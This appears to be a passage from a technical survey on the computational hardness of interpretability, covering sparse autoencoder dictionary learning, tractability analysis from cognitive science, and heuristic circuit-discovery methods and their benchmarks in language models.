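Tillmann also proved that dictionary learning is NP-hard even when the dictionary has only as many vectors as there are dimensions. If those vectors are linearly independent, each activation has exactly one code, and inverting the dictionary matrix gives that code. Sparse coding is then easy, so all the difficulty lies in choosing the dictionary.

With the dictionary vectors (1,0) and (0,1), the codes for the activations (1,1), (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1) have six nonzero entries in total. With (1,1) and (1,0), the total is five, because the first three activations need one entry each and the last needs two, since (0,1) = (1,1) − (1,0). In general, finding the dictionary with the lowest total means finding an invertible matrix that produces as many zeros as possible when multiplied with the matrix of activations. Theorists already knew that problem was NP-hard when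 Razaviyayn, Tseng and Luo (2015) gave another proof in *Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation*, by reduction from a problem about splitting a graph in two.

Getting within a constant factor of the lowest total is also intractable if some problems in NP can't be solved in quasi-polynomial time (for example, n^(log n)). This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP.

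The problem is trivial if the dictionary can have as many vectors as there are activations, because each activation can then be its own dictionary vector. Autoencoders use far fewer vectors than that. For example, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 vectors on activations from 500 million tokens of text.

### When the dictionary vectors barely overlap

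The vectors in the hardness proof overlap heavily. The overlap between two vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which here is 1/3 if their sets share one element and 2/3 if they share two. A dictionary's coherence, μ, is the largest overlap between any two of its vectors, ignoring the sign. If the number of active features, k, is below (1 + 1/μ)/2, orthogonal matching pursuit always finds the right code.

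To see why, suppose the largest coefficient in the code is 1. Its vector overlaps the activation by at least 1 − (k − 1)μ, because each of the other k − 1 active vectors can reduce the overlap by at most μ. An inactive vector overlaps the activation by at most kμ. When k is below the limit, the first overlap is larger, so the method picks an active vector. After the refit, the unexplained part is still a combination of active vectors, so the same argument applies to the next choice, and k steps are enough. The code must also be unique, since the method can't end at two different codes.

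In the example with three sets, μ is 2/3 and the limit is 1.25. The guarantee therefore covers only activations with one active vector, but the example needs two.

When the number of vectors n exceeds the dimension m, the Welch bound implies that coherence is at least √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))). For 24,576 vectors in 768 dimensions this is 0.0355, so the guarantee covers at most 14 active features.

Autoencoders trained on language models use more. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) both used 768-dimensional activations, while Korznikov and colleagues used a larger model. The table gives the maximum number of active features that the guarantee could cover if the dictionary reached the Welch bound.

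| Autoencoder | Dimensions | Dictionary vectors | Guarantee covers at most | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues, GPT-2 small | 768 | 16,896 | 14 | 36 on average |
| Nelson and colleagues, Pythia-160M | 768 | 4,096 | 15 | 40 |
| Korznikov and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 73,728 | 24 | 80 to 320 |

The largest overlap between vectors in most dictionaries is also well above the Welch bound. Among 24,576 random vectors in 768 dimensions, it is usually about 0.21, so the guarantee covers at most two active features.

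### Why typical codes are easier

The coherence guarantee is weak because it covers the worst case, where all the overlaps add up instead of cancelling. With 40 active features of strength 1 and overlaps of 0.0355, an inactive vector could have an overlap of 40 × 0.0355 = 1.42 with the activation and look more active than any active feature. If the active features and their signs are random, most of these contributions cancel, and the typical total is about √40 × 0.0355 = 0.22. The number of active features a method can usually recover therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of dimensions, whereas the coherence limit grows only with the square root of the number of dimensions.

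In compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, a signal with k active features out of n can be recovered from m dimensions with high probability if the dictionary is random and m is at least C × k × ln(n/k) for some constant C. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, found in experiments that recovery begins to work at about C = 2. By that rule, 768 dimensions are enough for about 64 active features out of 24,576.

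These guarantees usually rely on the restricted isometry property, which means that every combination of a few dictionary vectors has nearly the same length as its code. Checking this for a trained dictionary would require testing all the combinations. Nelson and colleagues check only combinations that arise from the data. They prove that if two autoencoders meet this weaker condition, reconstruct activations accurately and have sufficiently varied codes, their dictionaries and codes are nearly the same, apart from order and sign.

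A stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. Suppose the dictionary contains (1,0), (0,1) and a vector in the direction of (1,1). The activation (2,1) is then twice the first vector plus the second, but it is also the first plus a multiple of the third, and both codes use two vectors.

Random codes make dictionary learning easier too. In 2012, Spielman, Wang and Wright gave a polynomial-time algorithm for dictionaries with as many vectors as dimensions, a case that is NP-hard in general. If the activations are the columns of a matrix Y and their codes are the columns of X, then Y = DX, where D is the dictionary. Because D is invertible, each row of X is a linear combination of the rows of Y. If the codes are random and sparse enough, the rows of X are the sparsest nonzero combinations, and linear programming can find them.

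In 2014, Arora, Ge and Moitra published an algorithm for dictionaries with more vectors than dimensions. If the dictionary vectors barely overlap, two activations with a large overlap probably share an active feature. The algorithm uses this to group activations by feature, then estimates each feature's vector from its group. Both algorithms can handle up to roughly √m active features per activation, where m is the number of dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 768 dimensions, that is about 28.

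In real networks, related features tend to appear together, and their vectors may overlap more than those of most features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that classical recovery theory assumes a fixed dictionary, whereas an autoencoder has to learn one from the activations of a nonlinear network.

### What a one-pass encoder loses

Even with the right dictionary, an autoencoder's encoder can produce worse codes than a search would. Researchers call this the amortisation gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap disappears only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation.

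O'Neill and colleagues proved that a linear map followed by a ReLU cannot do this when there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be active at once. Three dictionary vectors in a plane, at 120° to one another, illustrate the argument. When only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the linear map must give 1 in the first position and zero or less in the other two, so that the ReLU sets those two to zero. The same holds for features 2 and 3 in their own positions.

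When features 1 and 2 are both active, the map gives the sum of their two lists, which must be exactly 1 in each of the first two positions. Feature 2's list must therefore have a 0 in the first position, not a negative number, and feature 1's list must have a 0 in the second. The same argument for the other pairs leaves only the lists (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), which add up to (1,1,1). But the three dictionary vectors add up to zero, so the three lists a linear map gives for them must also add up to zero.

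An encoder that only computes each vector's overlap with the activation and applies a ReLU can make large errors. If feature 1 has strength 1 and feature 2 has strength 0.4, this encoder returns 0.8 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2. A search over codes with at most two positive entries would recover both strengths correctly.

The theorem is about exact codes for every possible combination, so a one-pass encoder may still do well on most activations. An encoder with several steps avoids the limitation. O'Neill and colleagues compared sparse coding with the autoencoder in tests with 16 features, three of them active, in 8 dimensions. Both methods had to learn the dictionary. The codes from sparse coding correlated with the true codes over 10% better than the autoencoder's did.

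O'Neill and colleagues also trained encoders on GPT-2 small. Adding a hidden layer to the encoder reduced the reconstruction error from 0.061 to 0.055 and the average number of active features from 36 to 31. It made features easier to describe in words, with a median score of 0.83 instead of about 0.6. An iterative search, which should give better codes than a single pass, also scored only about 0.6, but they suspect they had not tuned it well.

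Barin-Pacela and colleagues found in experiments that the dictionary was a bigger problem than the encoder. They gave FISTA, a standard iterative method for sparse coding, the true dictionary for up to 10,000 features. The correlation between its codes and the true ones was at least 0.95 for familiar combinations of features and at least 0.83 for new ones. With a dictionary from a trained autoencoder, FISTA did barely better than the autoencoder's own encoder, because many of the dictionary's vectors pointed in the wrong directions.

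A procedure that learned its own dictionary with FISTA reached a correlation of about 0.98 for 100 features, given enough data, but only about 0.3 for 10,000. In these tests, computing the codes was easy once the dictionary was correct, even though sparse coding is hard in the worst case. Learning a large dictionary was difficult, but the experiments don't show whether any efficient algorithm could have done better on the same data.

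### A training method with a guarantee

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) proved that a simplified method for training autoencoders recovers every feature under certain conditions. The method sets the biases so that each encoder neuron is active on a chosen small share of the activations. If the feature vectors are random, each feature has at least one neuron aligned almost exactly with it after a constant number of training steps.

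The proof requires that the number of active features stays constant as the dictionary grows, and that no feature is much rarer or weaker than the rest. It also requires that, among the activations that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature is well below 1/√n. Chen and colleagues tested this with n = 256 features in 48 dimensions, and recovery dropped sharply as the share approached 1/16.

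Many natural concepts violate this condition. Every picture of a golden retriever is also a picture of a dog, so the share for that pair is 1 regardless of the dictionary's size.

The proof also requires a very wide autoencoder, with about a million neurons per feature when there are three active features of equal strength and each neuron is active on 1% of inputs. In experiments, a few neurons per feature were enough, because neurons in a real autoencoder influence one another's training, which the proof doesn't account for. Once one neuron has learned a feature, training pushes the others toward it less strongly.

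### Tests with known features

Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active in each activation. Some features were much more common than others, as in real models. Four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. It was a TopK autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of features per activation. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none.

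By the rule with C = 2, recovering the codes would take about 200 dimensions, so standard methods would probably fail to find them even with the true dictionary. Even so, TopK found nearly every feature vector in the version with equal frequencies. Training can evidently solve some large instances of dictionary learning, but small changes to the data or the autoencoder can determine whether it succeeds.

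*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features active at a time. Some features occur together more often than they would by chance, and about two thirds belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature appears only with a more general one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used autoencoders with only 4,096 dictionary vectors because they assumed that real models also have more features than any autoencoder can represent.

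The best autoencoder detected its features with an average F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Linear classifiers that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained with the correct answers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Such a classifier compares a weighted sum with a threshold, much as a neuron in an autoencoder's encoder does. One-pass encoders can therefore detect these features well, and most of the shortfall must come from what the autoencoders learned.

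### When the best code is the wrong one

When features form a hierarchy, the wrong dictionary can give sparser codes than the right one. Suppose 100 activations contain the feature "dog" and 20 of those also contain "golden retriever", always with the same strength as "dog". With the true features, the codes have 120 nonzero entries. If the dictionary instead has one vector for "dog" and another for "dog and golden retriever" combined, each activation needs only one entry, so the codes have 100. The reconstruction is just as good, but the "dog" vector is now inactive for golden retrievers. Researchers call this feature absorption. A more powerful search would not prevent it, because the objective favors the sparser solution.

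The same can happen within a single code. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three features have the vectors (1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1) and strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The last two partly cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2), and an autoencoder returns the strengths 0.5, 0.2 and 0. This code reconstructs the activation exactly and uses fewer features than the true code, so an exact solver would return it too, although Cui and colleagues present the result as a limitation of autoencoders. They prove that the true features are optimal when features are so rare that two are almost never active together.

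Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a case where a stronger search produced worse features. They tested autoencoders that replace the encoder with matching pursuit, a greedy search like the one described earlier. These autoencoders had the lowest reconstruction error of the types tested but recovered the true features poorly. When the features overlapped more, the autoencoders' reconstruction error fell further, but they recovered the features even less well. With room for only a quarter of the features, an autoencoder can lower its error by mixing several features into one vector, and a more flexible search gives it more ways to do so.

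Nelson and colleagues found a similar contrast between synthetic and real data. They trained pairs of autoencoders from different random starting points and measured how much each pair agreed on which features were active. On synthetic data with independent features, replacing the one-pass encoder with a five-step one raised agreement from 49% to almost 100%. On activations from Pythia-160M, the same change reduced the error from 0.179 to 0.148, but agreement fell from 53% to 38%. They attribute this fall to difficulties in training the more complex encoder. Real activations may also have many different codes that are almost equally good, in which case better optimisation would not make the features more stable.

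Researchers don't know whether language model activations are sums of a few fixed vectors, so *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) studies what optimal dictionaries look like without assuming that the data have this form.

On real models, there are no known features to compare with, and the usual scores are a poor substitute. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with partly random components on Gemma-2-2B. In one version, each dictionary vector had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with a random starting direction. These baselines scored almost as well as ordinary autoencoders on an automated test of how interpretable their features are (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting concepts with a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and on making targeted edits to the model (0.73 against 0.72). A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to a random direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 to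 a real feature, so the baselines may have learned a good deal about the model. But such a vector is still 53° away from the feature, and an error that large barely affects the scores.

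## Tractability analysis in cognitive science and its use for interpretability

Cognitive scientists were using complexity theory to judge theories of the mind before anyone applied it to circuits in artificial networks. People recognise faces and follow conversations within seconds, with brains of limited size. If a theory implies that they do so by solving a problem that would take centuries, the theory is probably wrong, however well it fits small experiments.

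According to the Tractable Cognition thesis, which van Rooij examined in the dissertation *Tractable cognition*, human abilities must be functions that a system can compute with realistic resources. Tsotsos had applied similar reasoning to vision in 1990. Searching an image for a target is NP-complete if the search doesn't use knowledge of the target, but takes linear time if it does, which suggests that the brain uses such knowledge. Frixione argued in 2001 that tractability limits which abilities can exist, not just how well people perform them.

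The strictest version of the thesis equates "tractable" with polynomial time. This may exclude correct theories, because a function that is hard in general can be easy on the inputs people encounter. A looser version requires only fixed-parameter tractability, for a parameter that is small in everyday life. The chapter *Tractability and the computational mind* reviews evidence from categorisation, language and social reasoning. The looser version holds in several cases where the strict one fails, but in one case of social reasoning, how hard people found the problems did not match their computational complexity.

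### The revision cycle

The textbook *Cognition and Intractability* (van Rooij, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2019) covers the mathematics behind a cycle of analysis and revision. Researchers describe a cognitive ability as a function from inputs to outputs and try to prove it intractable. If they succeed, they look for the features of the input that cause the difficulty. They then restrict the theory to inputs where those features are small, or replace the function, and check that the new version is tractable. Experiments can test the revised theory.

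van Rooij, Evans and colleagues (2008), in *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*, illustrate the search for causes with Gentner's theory of analogy. In an analogy between the solar system and an atom, the sun corresponds to the nucleus and the planets to electrons. The theory holds that people look for the pairing that preserves the largest system of relations, which is NP-hard.

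One possible restriction is on the number of objects. With five objects on each side, there are 1,546 ways to pair some, all or none of them, and checking which relations match is quick for each pairing. With 20 objects on each side, there are more than 10¹⁸ pairings. A theory with this restriction implies that extra objects should be much harder for people to handle than extra relations, which an experiment could test.

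Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010) warn in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* that a revision can look easier than the original without being easier, using variants of SAT as examples.

| Revised problem | Tractable? |
|---|---|
| Answer SAT correctly more often than a random guess | no |
| Make a chosen number of clauses true | no |
| Answer SAT when each clause has at most two variables | yes |
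| Make as many clauses true as possible when each has at most two variables | no |

Settling for less than perfection is therefore not enough to make a problem tractable, and a tractable problem can still demand a perfect answer.

Whether these problems are hard also depends on exactly how they are defined. Beating a random guess is hard only if the procedure must do so by a fixed margin, for example by being right 51% of the time. Without that requirement, a program could try one random assignment, answer "yes" if it satisfies the formula, and otherwise flip a coin very slightly biased towards "no". It would be right more than half the time on every formula, but by too small a margin to be useful. Similarly, making a chosen number of clauses true is hard if the number can be as high as the total, but easy if it is at most half, because either any given assignment or its exact opposite makes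 at least half the clauses true.

### Why a heuristic does not rescue a theory

Many psychologists respond to a proof that a theory is intractable by proposing that people use a heuristic. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham argue that this does not improve the theory.

Thagard's theory of coherence is one of their examples. Some pairs of beliefs support each other, so a person should accept both or reject both. Other pairs conflict, so the person should accept only one. According to the theory, people settle on the choice that satisfies the most of these constraints, but finding that choice is NP-hard. Suppose a psychologist keeps this theory but adds that people use a fast heuristic. If P ≠ NP, the heuristic must fail to give the best choice for some set of beliefs. The theory and the heuristic then predict different answers for that set, so an experiment can confirm at most one of them. The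 psychologist could drop the original function and say that people compute whatever the heuristic computes. That is consistent, but it is a new theory that needs its own justification.

One defense of a heuristic is that it is almost always right. Van Rooij and colleagues answer that if it failed on only finitely many inputs, adding a table of those inputs would turn it into an exact algorithm. This answer does not apply to a heuristic that makes infinitely many errors at a tiny rate. Such heuristics can exist even for NP-complete problems, as the padded problems described earlier show. Another defense is that the heuristic is right on every input people meet. The psychologist should then say which inputs those are and show that the function restricted to them is tractable, which revises the theory.

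Another defence is that the heuristic's answer is always close to the best one. Suppose it never differed from the best choice on more than 3 of 30 beliefs. Only 4,526 choices are that close to any given answer, so a program could check them all and find the best. This check takes polynomial time for any fixed number of differences, so no fast heuristic can be this accurate on every input unless P = NP. But the proof measures an answer's closeness by how many beliefs differ, not by how many constraints it satisfies. A greedy method that decides one belief at a time can always satisfy at least half the constraints, so a theory that people reach a modest level of coherence could still be tractable.

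Gigerenzer has proposed that people have a toolbox of simple heuristics, each suited to a different environment. To solve a coherence problem, a person with a fixed number of tools could run them all and keep the answer that satisfies the most constraints. If every case had a tool that solved it, this method would solve coherence quickly, so no such toolbox can cover every case unless P = NP. Evolution might have supplied tools that suit the cases people face, but Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) argue in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* that this only moves the intractability to evolution.

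### The scientist's own problem

Tractability analysis also applies to the problems scientists face. Ramaswamy's *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding* (2019) considers an experimenter who can stimulate or silence any neurons in an animal and see whether a behaviour survives. It shows that six questions, such as which smallest set of neurons is enough for the behaviour, are intractable in general. They stay intractable if the experimenter has the complete wiring diagram or even an exact simulation. Counting the minimal necessary sets of a given size can be hard even when the circuit consists of separate modules.

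Ramaswamy compared this with the number of experiments that are feasible. Most of the species considered have more neurons than there are seconds in their lifespan, so at one experiment per second, an animal would die before the experimenter had tested each neuron once. Finding a quasi-minimal circuit, by contrast, takes only about 37 experiments in a brain with 100 billion neurons.

Ramaswamy concludes that the six questions require exponentially many experiments unless P = NP, but P ≠ NP would rule out only polynomial-time methods. The limit also applies to the combined time for the experiments and the computation between them. For example, in a circuit built to encode Clique, the wiring diagram already shows the graph, so someone with unlimited computing power could find the answer with few experiments, if any.

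The journal eLife reviewed the paper in 2020. In the decision letter, the reviewers called the issue extremely important but objected that the worst case may not be typical of brains. They asked for an analysis of more realistic circuits, ideally including deep networks. They also questioned whether understanding a circuit requires answering the six questions, since someone may understand a simple chain of neurons, in the sense of knowing what it computes and how, without being able to answer any of them.

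*How hard is cognitive science?* (Rich, de Haan and colleagues, 2021) considers a scientist who has a perfect record of how a system behaves in different situations. The scientist must find a function that fits the record and can be described within a set length. This is intractable for some descriptive languages, although checking a proposed description is quick. Without a limit on length, no algorithm can do it for every language. Requiring the description to fit only half the record does not make the task tractable.

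Rich and colleagues recommend that the field allow an unlimited variety of methods, because no fixed set of efficient procedures can solve an intractable problem. But even a set that grew polynomially with the size of the problem would probably not be enough, since a computer could run them all in turn and check their results. Variety still helps in practice, because one method may succeed on a case where another fails.

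In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) proved that finding a circuit sufficient for a behaviour, even approximately, is intractable for a researcher who has a complete map of the network and can observe and change every part of it.

### Moving to artificial networks

Artificial networks provide this kind of access, so some neuroscientists and psychologists hoped that trained networks would offer a shortcut to theories of cognition. Adolfi and colleagues tested this hope in 2024 with their first theorems on sufficient circuits, and concluded that full access does not by itself make questions about a network tractable. They recommended looking for restrictions on architectures or inputs, which is the next step of the revision cycle.

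Access still makes experiments faster, but how much that helps depends on the query. In a day, one experiment per second is enough to test every subset of 16 components, and a thousand per second raises that to only 26 components. The same speedup would cut the time to test every removal of up to three attention heads in GPT-2 small from nearly six days to eight minutes.

A circuit also leaves much of a mechanism unexplained. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) propose in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that a full explanation should cover four levels, adapted from work by the neuroscientists David Marr and Tomaso Poggio in the 1970s. The paper's example is how a language model recalls facts.

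| Level | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computational problem | Input and output | From "France" and "capital", produce "Paris" |
| Algorithm | The steps | Boost attributes linked to the subject and the relation, combine them, pick the strongest |
| Primitives | Basic operations | A memory that detects a pattern and returns associated information |
| Implementation | Parts of the network | Perceptron or attention layers |

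Findings at one level narrow the options at the others. Vilas and colleagues describe a case where researchers lacked this guidance. Researchers had traced factual information to the middle perceptron layers of a GPT model, but changing those layers did not edit the facts as expected. Vilas and colleagues suggest that the layers' role might have been clearer if someone had first worked out the steps the model uses to recall a fact.

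The tractable cognition thesis applies at the top level. One pass through a transformer takes polynomial time, so if P ≠ NP, any theory in which a single pass solves an NP-hard problem exactly for inputs of every length must be wrong. Vilas and colleagues recommend checking proposed abilities this way. The check does not constrain their own example, recall, because they define it over a fixed set of facts, so a lookup table could perform it. The check would matter more for abilities such as planning, where the problems can grow in size.

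They also want researchers to run severe tests, which a wrong explanation would probably fail. Researchers can check whether a method is severe enough by applying it to a system whose design is known and seeing whether it rejects false accounts of that system. An explanation's predictions should differ from those for an untrained model. The explanation should also account for failures, for example by separating facts the model never learned from facts that a badly worded prompt fails to bring out. Researchers should also check whether the mechanism is the same for other subjects, other training runs and larger models.

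### Choosing a query by its use

In their 2025 paper on circuit queries, Adolfi and colleagues describe circuits in terms of affordances, meaning what a circuit allows someone to do, such as describe, explain, predict or control a network. They show that some modest queries are tractable and still have useful affordances. A researcher can therefore start from the intended use and choose the weakest query that serves it. Ramaswamy had made a related proposal for neuroscience, which orders questions about neural circuits by how many experiments each one takes.

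The table applies this approach to results from earlier sections.

| Use | Query that may be enough | Cost | More demanding query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a place to start studying a behaviour | Quasi-minimal circuit | About 20 checks for a million neurons | Smallest circuit: NP-hard |
| Steering one output | Quasi-minimal patch | Polynomial | Smallest patch: NP-hard |
| Limiting how often a circuit fails in normal use | Agreement on random samples | 3,000 samples for a limit of 0.1% | Agreement on every input: coNP-complete |
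| Disabling an ability that may have backups | Necessary circuit | NP-hard | |

The answer to a weak query may not serve the purpose the query was chosen for. For example, a quasi-minimal circuit can be the whole network, so the researcher has to examine the circuit itself as well as the guarantee. For disabling an ability, even the weakest suitable query is computationally hard, and a search limited to a short list of components may miss a backup component that also supports the ability.

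The choice can also extend beyond circuits. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. It considers the code far easier to understand and suggests that neuroscientists focus on learning and development. This approach suits someone who wants to know why networks of a certain kind learn to recognise objects, but it is less useful for finding out whether a particular trained model contains a backdoor, because the same code can produce models with and without one.

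### Where the analogy breaks down

In cognitive science, an intractability proof counts against a theory of an ability because people evidently have that ability. Interpretability researchers have no evidence that anyone can find the smallest circuit in a large network. A proof that this is hard therefore does not show that they have misdescribed the problem, since it may be one that nobody can solve in general.

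The argument against heuristics also applies only partly to circuit search. A psychologist's heuristic is a claim about what people do, whereas a circuit search is a tool, which can be useful without computing any simple function exactly. The argument does apply to claims about the search's results. A greedy search that stops at a single-removal-minimal circuit has not answered the query for the smallest circuit, so its user should not describe the result as the smallest circuit.

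Time limits differ too. A person has to understand a sentence before the conversation moves on, but a laboratory can spend months analysing one model that millions of people will use. The laboratory may therefore be able to run a polynomial-time algorithm that is far too slow for a brain, or an exponential search over a few dozen components. This advantage shrinks if the laboratory has to repeat the analysis for every new version of the model.

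Laboratories can also change the networks they study. A psychologist who restricts a theory to certain inputs has to show that people mainly face those inputs, whereas a laboratory can train a network to satisfy a restriction, for example by giving each neuron only a few connections. The laboratory then has to find out how much the restriction reduces performance.

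## Why heuristic circuit discovery often works

Despite the hardness results, researchers regularly search the 32,491 connections of GPT-2 small and find one or two hundred that reproduce most of a behaviour. The common search methods guarantee neither a faithful circuit nor a small one. They differ mainly in how they estimate which connections matter, and they take anywhere from seconds to hours to run.

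### What the searches compute

Most methods need pairs of prompts that call for different answers. In the name-completion task that Mahale used, the clean prompt mentions Mary once and John twice. The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name, so that nothing favours Mary over John. To remove a connection, the methods patch it with the value it carries on the corrupted prompt. A common measure of the damage is the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's, which is 0 when they are identical.

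#### Testing connections one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, a greedy search that starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output. At each component, it patches the incoming connections one at a time, runs the model after each patch, and permanently removes the connection if the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ.

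The threshold limits how much each removal can raise the divergence, but not the total increase. With τ = 0.01, removing 32,000 connections could in principle raise the divergence to 320, whereas guessing between the two names gives a divergence of only about 0.69.

ACDC needs one forward pass per connection it tests. The number of connections, and therefore of passes, grows only with the square of the number of components, although *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) describes the growth as exponential.

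#### Scores from gradients

Syed and colleagues' own method, edge attribution patching, estimates the effect of every patch at once. It runs the model on both prompts, then uses one backward pass to compute how sensitive the loss L is to each component's input. The score of the connection from component u to component v is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL,

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts and ∇ᵥL is the gradient with respect to v's input. The circuit consists of the connections with the largest scores, ignoring signs.

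This estimate can fail when a component has a backup. Suppose the output is min(1, s + t), where s and t are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. On the clean prompt, s + t is 2, so a small change to either doesn't affect the output, and both connections score 0. But a circuit that leaves out both outputs 0 instead of 1.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reduces this problem with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several blends of the two prompts, usually five. In the example, s and t both take the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The gradient is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the others, so each connection scores 0.4 and the circuit keeps both. ACDC would remove whichever it tested first and keep the other.

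#### Learned masks

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) describes Edge Pruning, which gives each connection a mask between 0 and 1 that blends its clean and corrupted values. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to keep both the divergence and the number of connections low, while the model's weights stay fixed. Rounding then sets each mask to 0 or 1. In the example, masks of ½ on both s and t would preserve the output, but rounding could remove both connections. Random noise during training reduces this risk by pushing masks towards 0 and 1.

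Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three approaches on name completion with 30 sentence templates. Each circuit left out about 96.6% of GPT-2 small's connections.

| Method | Divergence, 200 prompts | Seconds, 200 prompts | Divergence, 100,000 prompts | Seconds, 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 | not run | not run |
| Attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 | 3.78 | 12,260 |
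| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 | 0.20 | 3,042 |

More data did not help attribution patching, so its errors probably came from the approximation rather than from a small sample. At this size, even ACDC's circuit did worse than guessing between the two names.

Edge Pruning also works on much larger models. In CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million connections, it found a circuit of 1,041 connections for evaluating Boolean expressions. The circuit was right 79% of the time and the full model 82%, but they gave the same answer on only 90% of the prompts. Searching this model for circuits used 32 high-end graphics processors.

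#### Attribution graphs

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs for finding circuits made of learned features. The researchers replace the model's perceptron layers with sparse features that predict each layer's output, much like the features of a sparse autoencoder. They then freeze the attention patterns and normalisation at the values observed on a single prompt. Each feature's input is then a weighted sum of earlier activations, so one backward pass from a feature gives the exact contribution of everything before it. Pruning keeps the features that contribute most to the answer.

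The contributions are exact only for the frozen replacement model. Separate error terms represent whatever the features fail to reproduce. The graph does not explain why the model attends to particular words.

#### Two methods from 2026

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitLasso, which records a model's activations and uses sparse linear regression to predict later ones from earlier ones, without intervening on the model. Each nonzero coefficient becomes a connection in the circuit. The method is fast enough for dictionaries with tens of thousands of features, but a coefficient can reflect a correlation instead of an influence. In GPT-2 small, it linked a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self", probably because the two often appear in the same sentences.

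*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that prunes circuits. The method first uses attribution scores to narrow GPT-2 small to 3,000 candidate connections. The policy then removes connections in batches, with a reward for small circuits and a large penalty if faithfulness falls below a target. Khadka trained the policy on twelve variants of three behaviours and tested it on seven others. After brief extra training on each new behaviour, it found circuits with 290 to 700 connections and faithfulness scores from 0.89 to nearly 1.

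The table gives the approximate cost of each method. For the first four methods and CircuitLasso, the costs are per prompt pair or batch.

| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| ACDC | one forward pass per connection tested |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward passes, 1 backward |
| With integrated gradients, five points | about 6 forward passes, 5 backward |
| Edge Pruning | forward and backward passes at every training step |
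| Attribution graph | 1 forward pass, then 1 backward pass per feature traced |
| CircuitLasso | 1 forward pass, then a regression |
| MechRL | about 2,500 forward passes per behaviour, after 600,000 for training |

MechRL needs about 40,000 additional passes to train for a new behaviour. ACDC needed between 3,401 and 19,940 passes per behaviour in the same experiments, so MechRL's learned policy did not save computation.

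### Networks with a known answer

Researchers can test a circuit search on a network whose circuit they built themselves, for example by using Tracr to compile a short program into transformer weights. With zero-ablation, ACDC and Edge Pruning both perfectly recovered the circuits of two Tracr programs, one that reverses a list and one that computes the proportion of x's in a sequence. ACDC did poorly on the same programs when Conmy and colleagues patched in activations from other inputs instead. With zero-ablation it succeeded even at thresholds close to zero, which suggests that the unneeded connections had no effect. Few connections in an ordinary trained network are so easy to rule out.

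InterpBench, a set of 86 small transformers trained to contain known circuits, is more realistic. Yin and colleagues tested 17 of its tasks, counting both missing and superfluous connections as errors. CircuitLasso averaged 3.2 errors per task in 16 seconds, attribution patching 3.6 in 34 seconds, and the integrated-gradient version 3.0 in 49 seconds. Most of the errors were missing connections. Yin and colleagues did not compare CircuitLasso with learned masks.

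### Results on a shared benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods of searching for circuits on four kinds of task in four language models. One of its metrics is the average, over circuits of many sizes, of the gap between the circuit's preference for the right answer and the full model's. A perfect score is 0, and random circuits score about 0.7.

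*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition on this benchmark. The best gap on name completion was between 0.01 and 0.03 for every model. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, the best gap was 0.18 for Llama-3.1 8B, the only model that answered well enough to be included.

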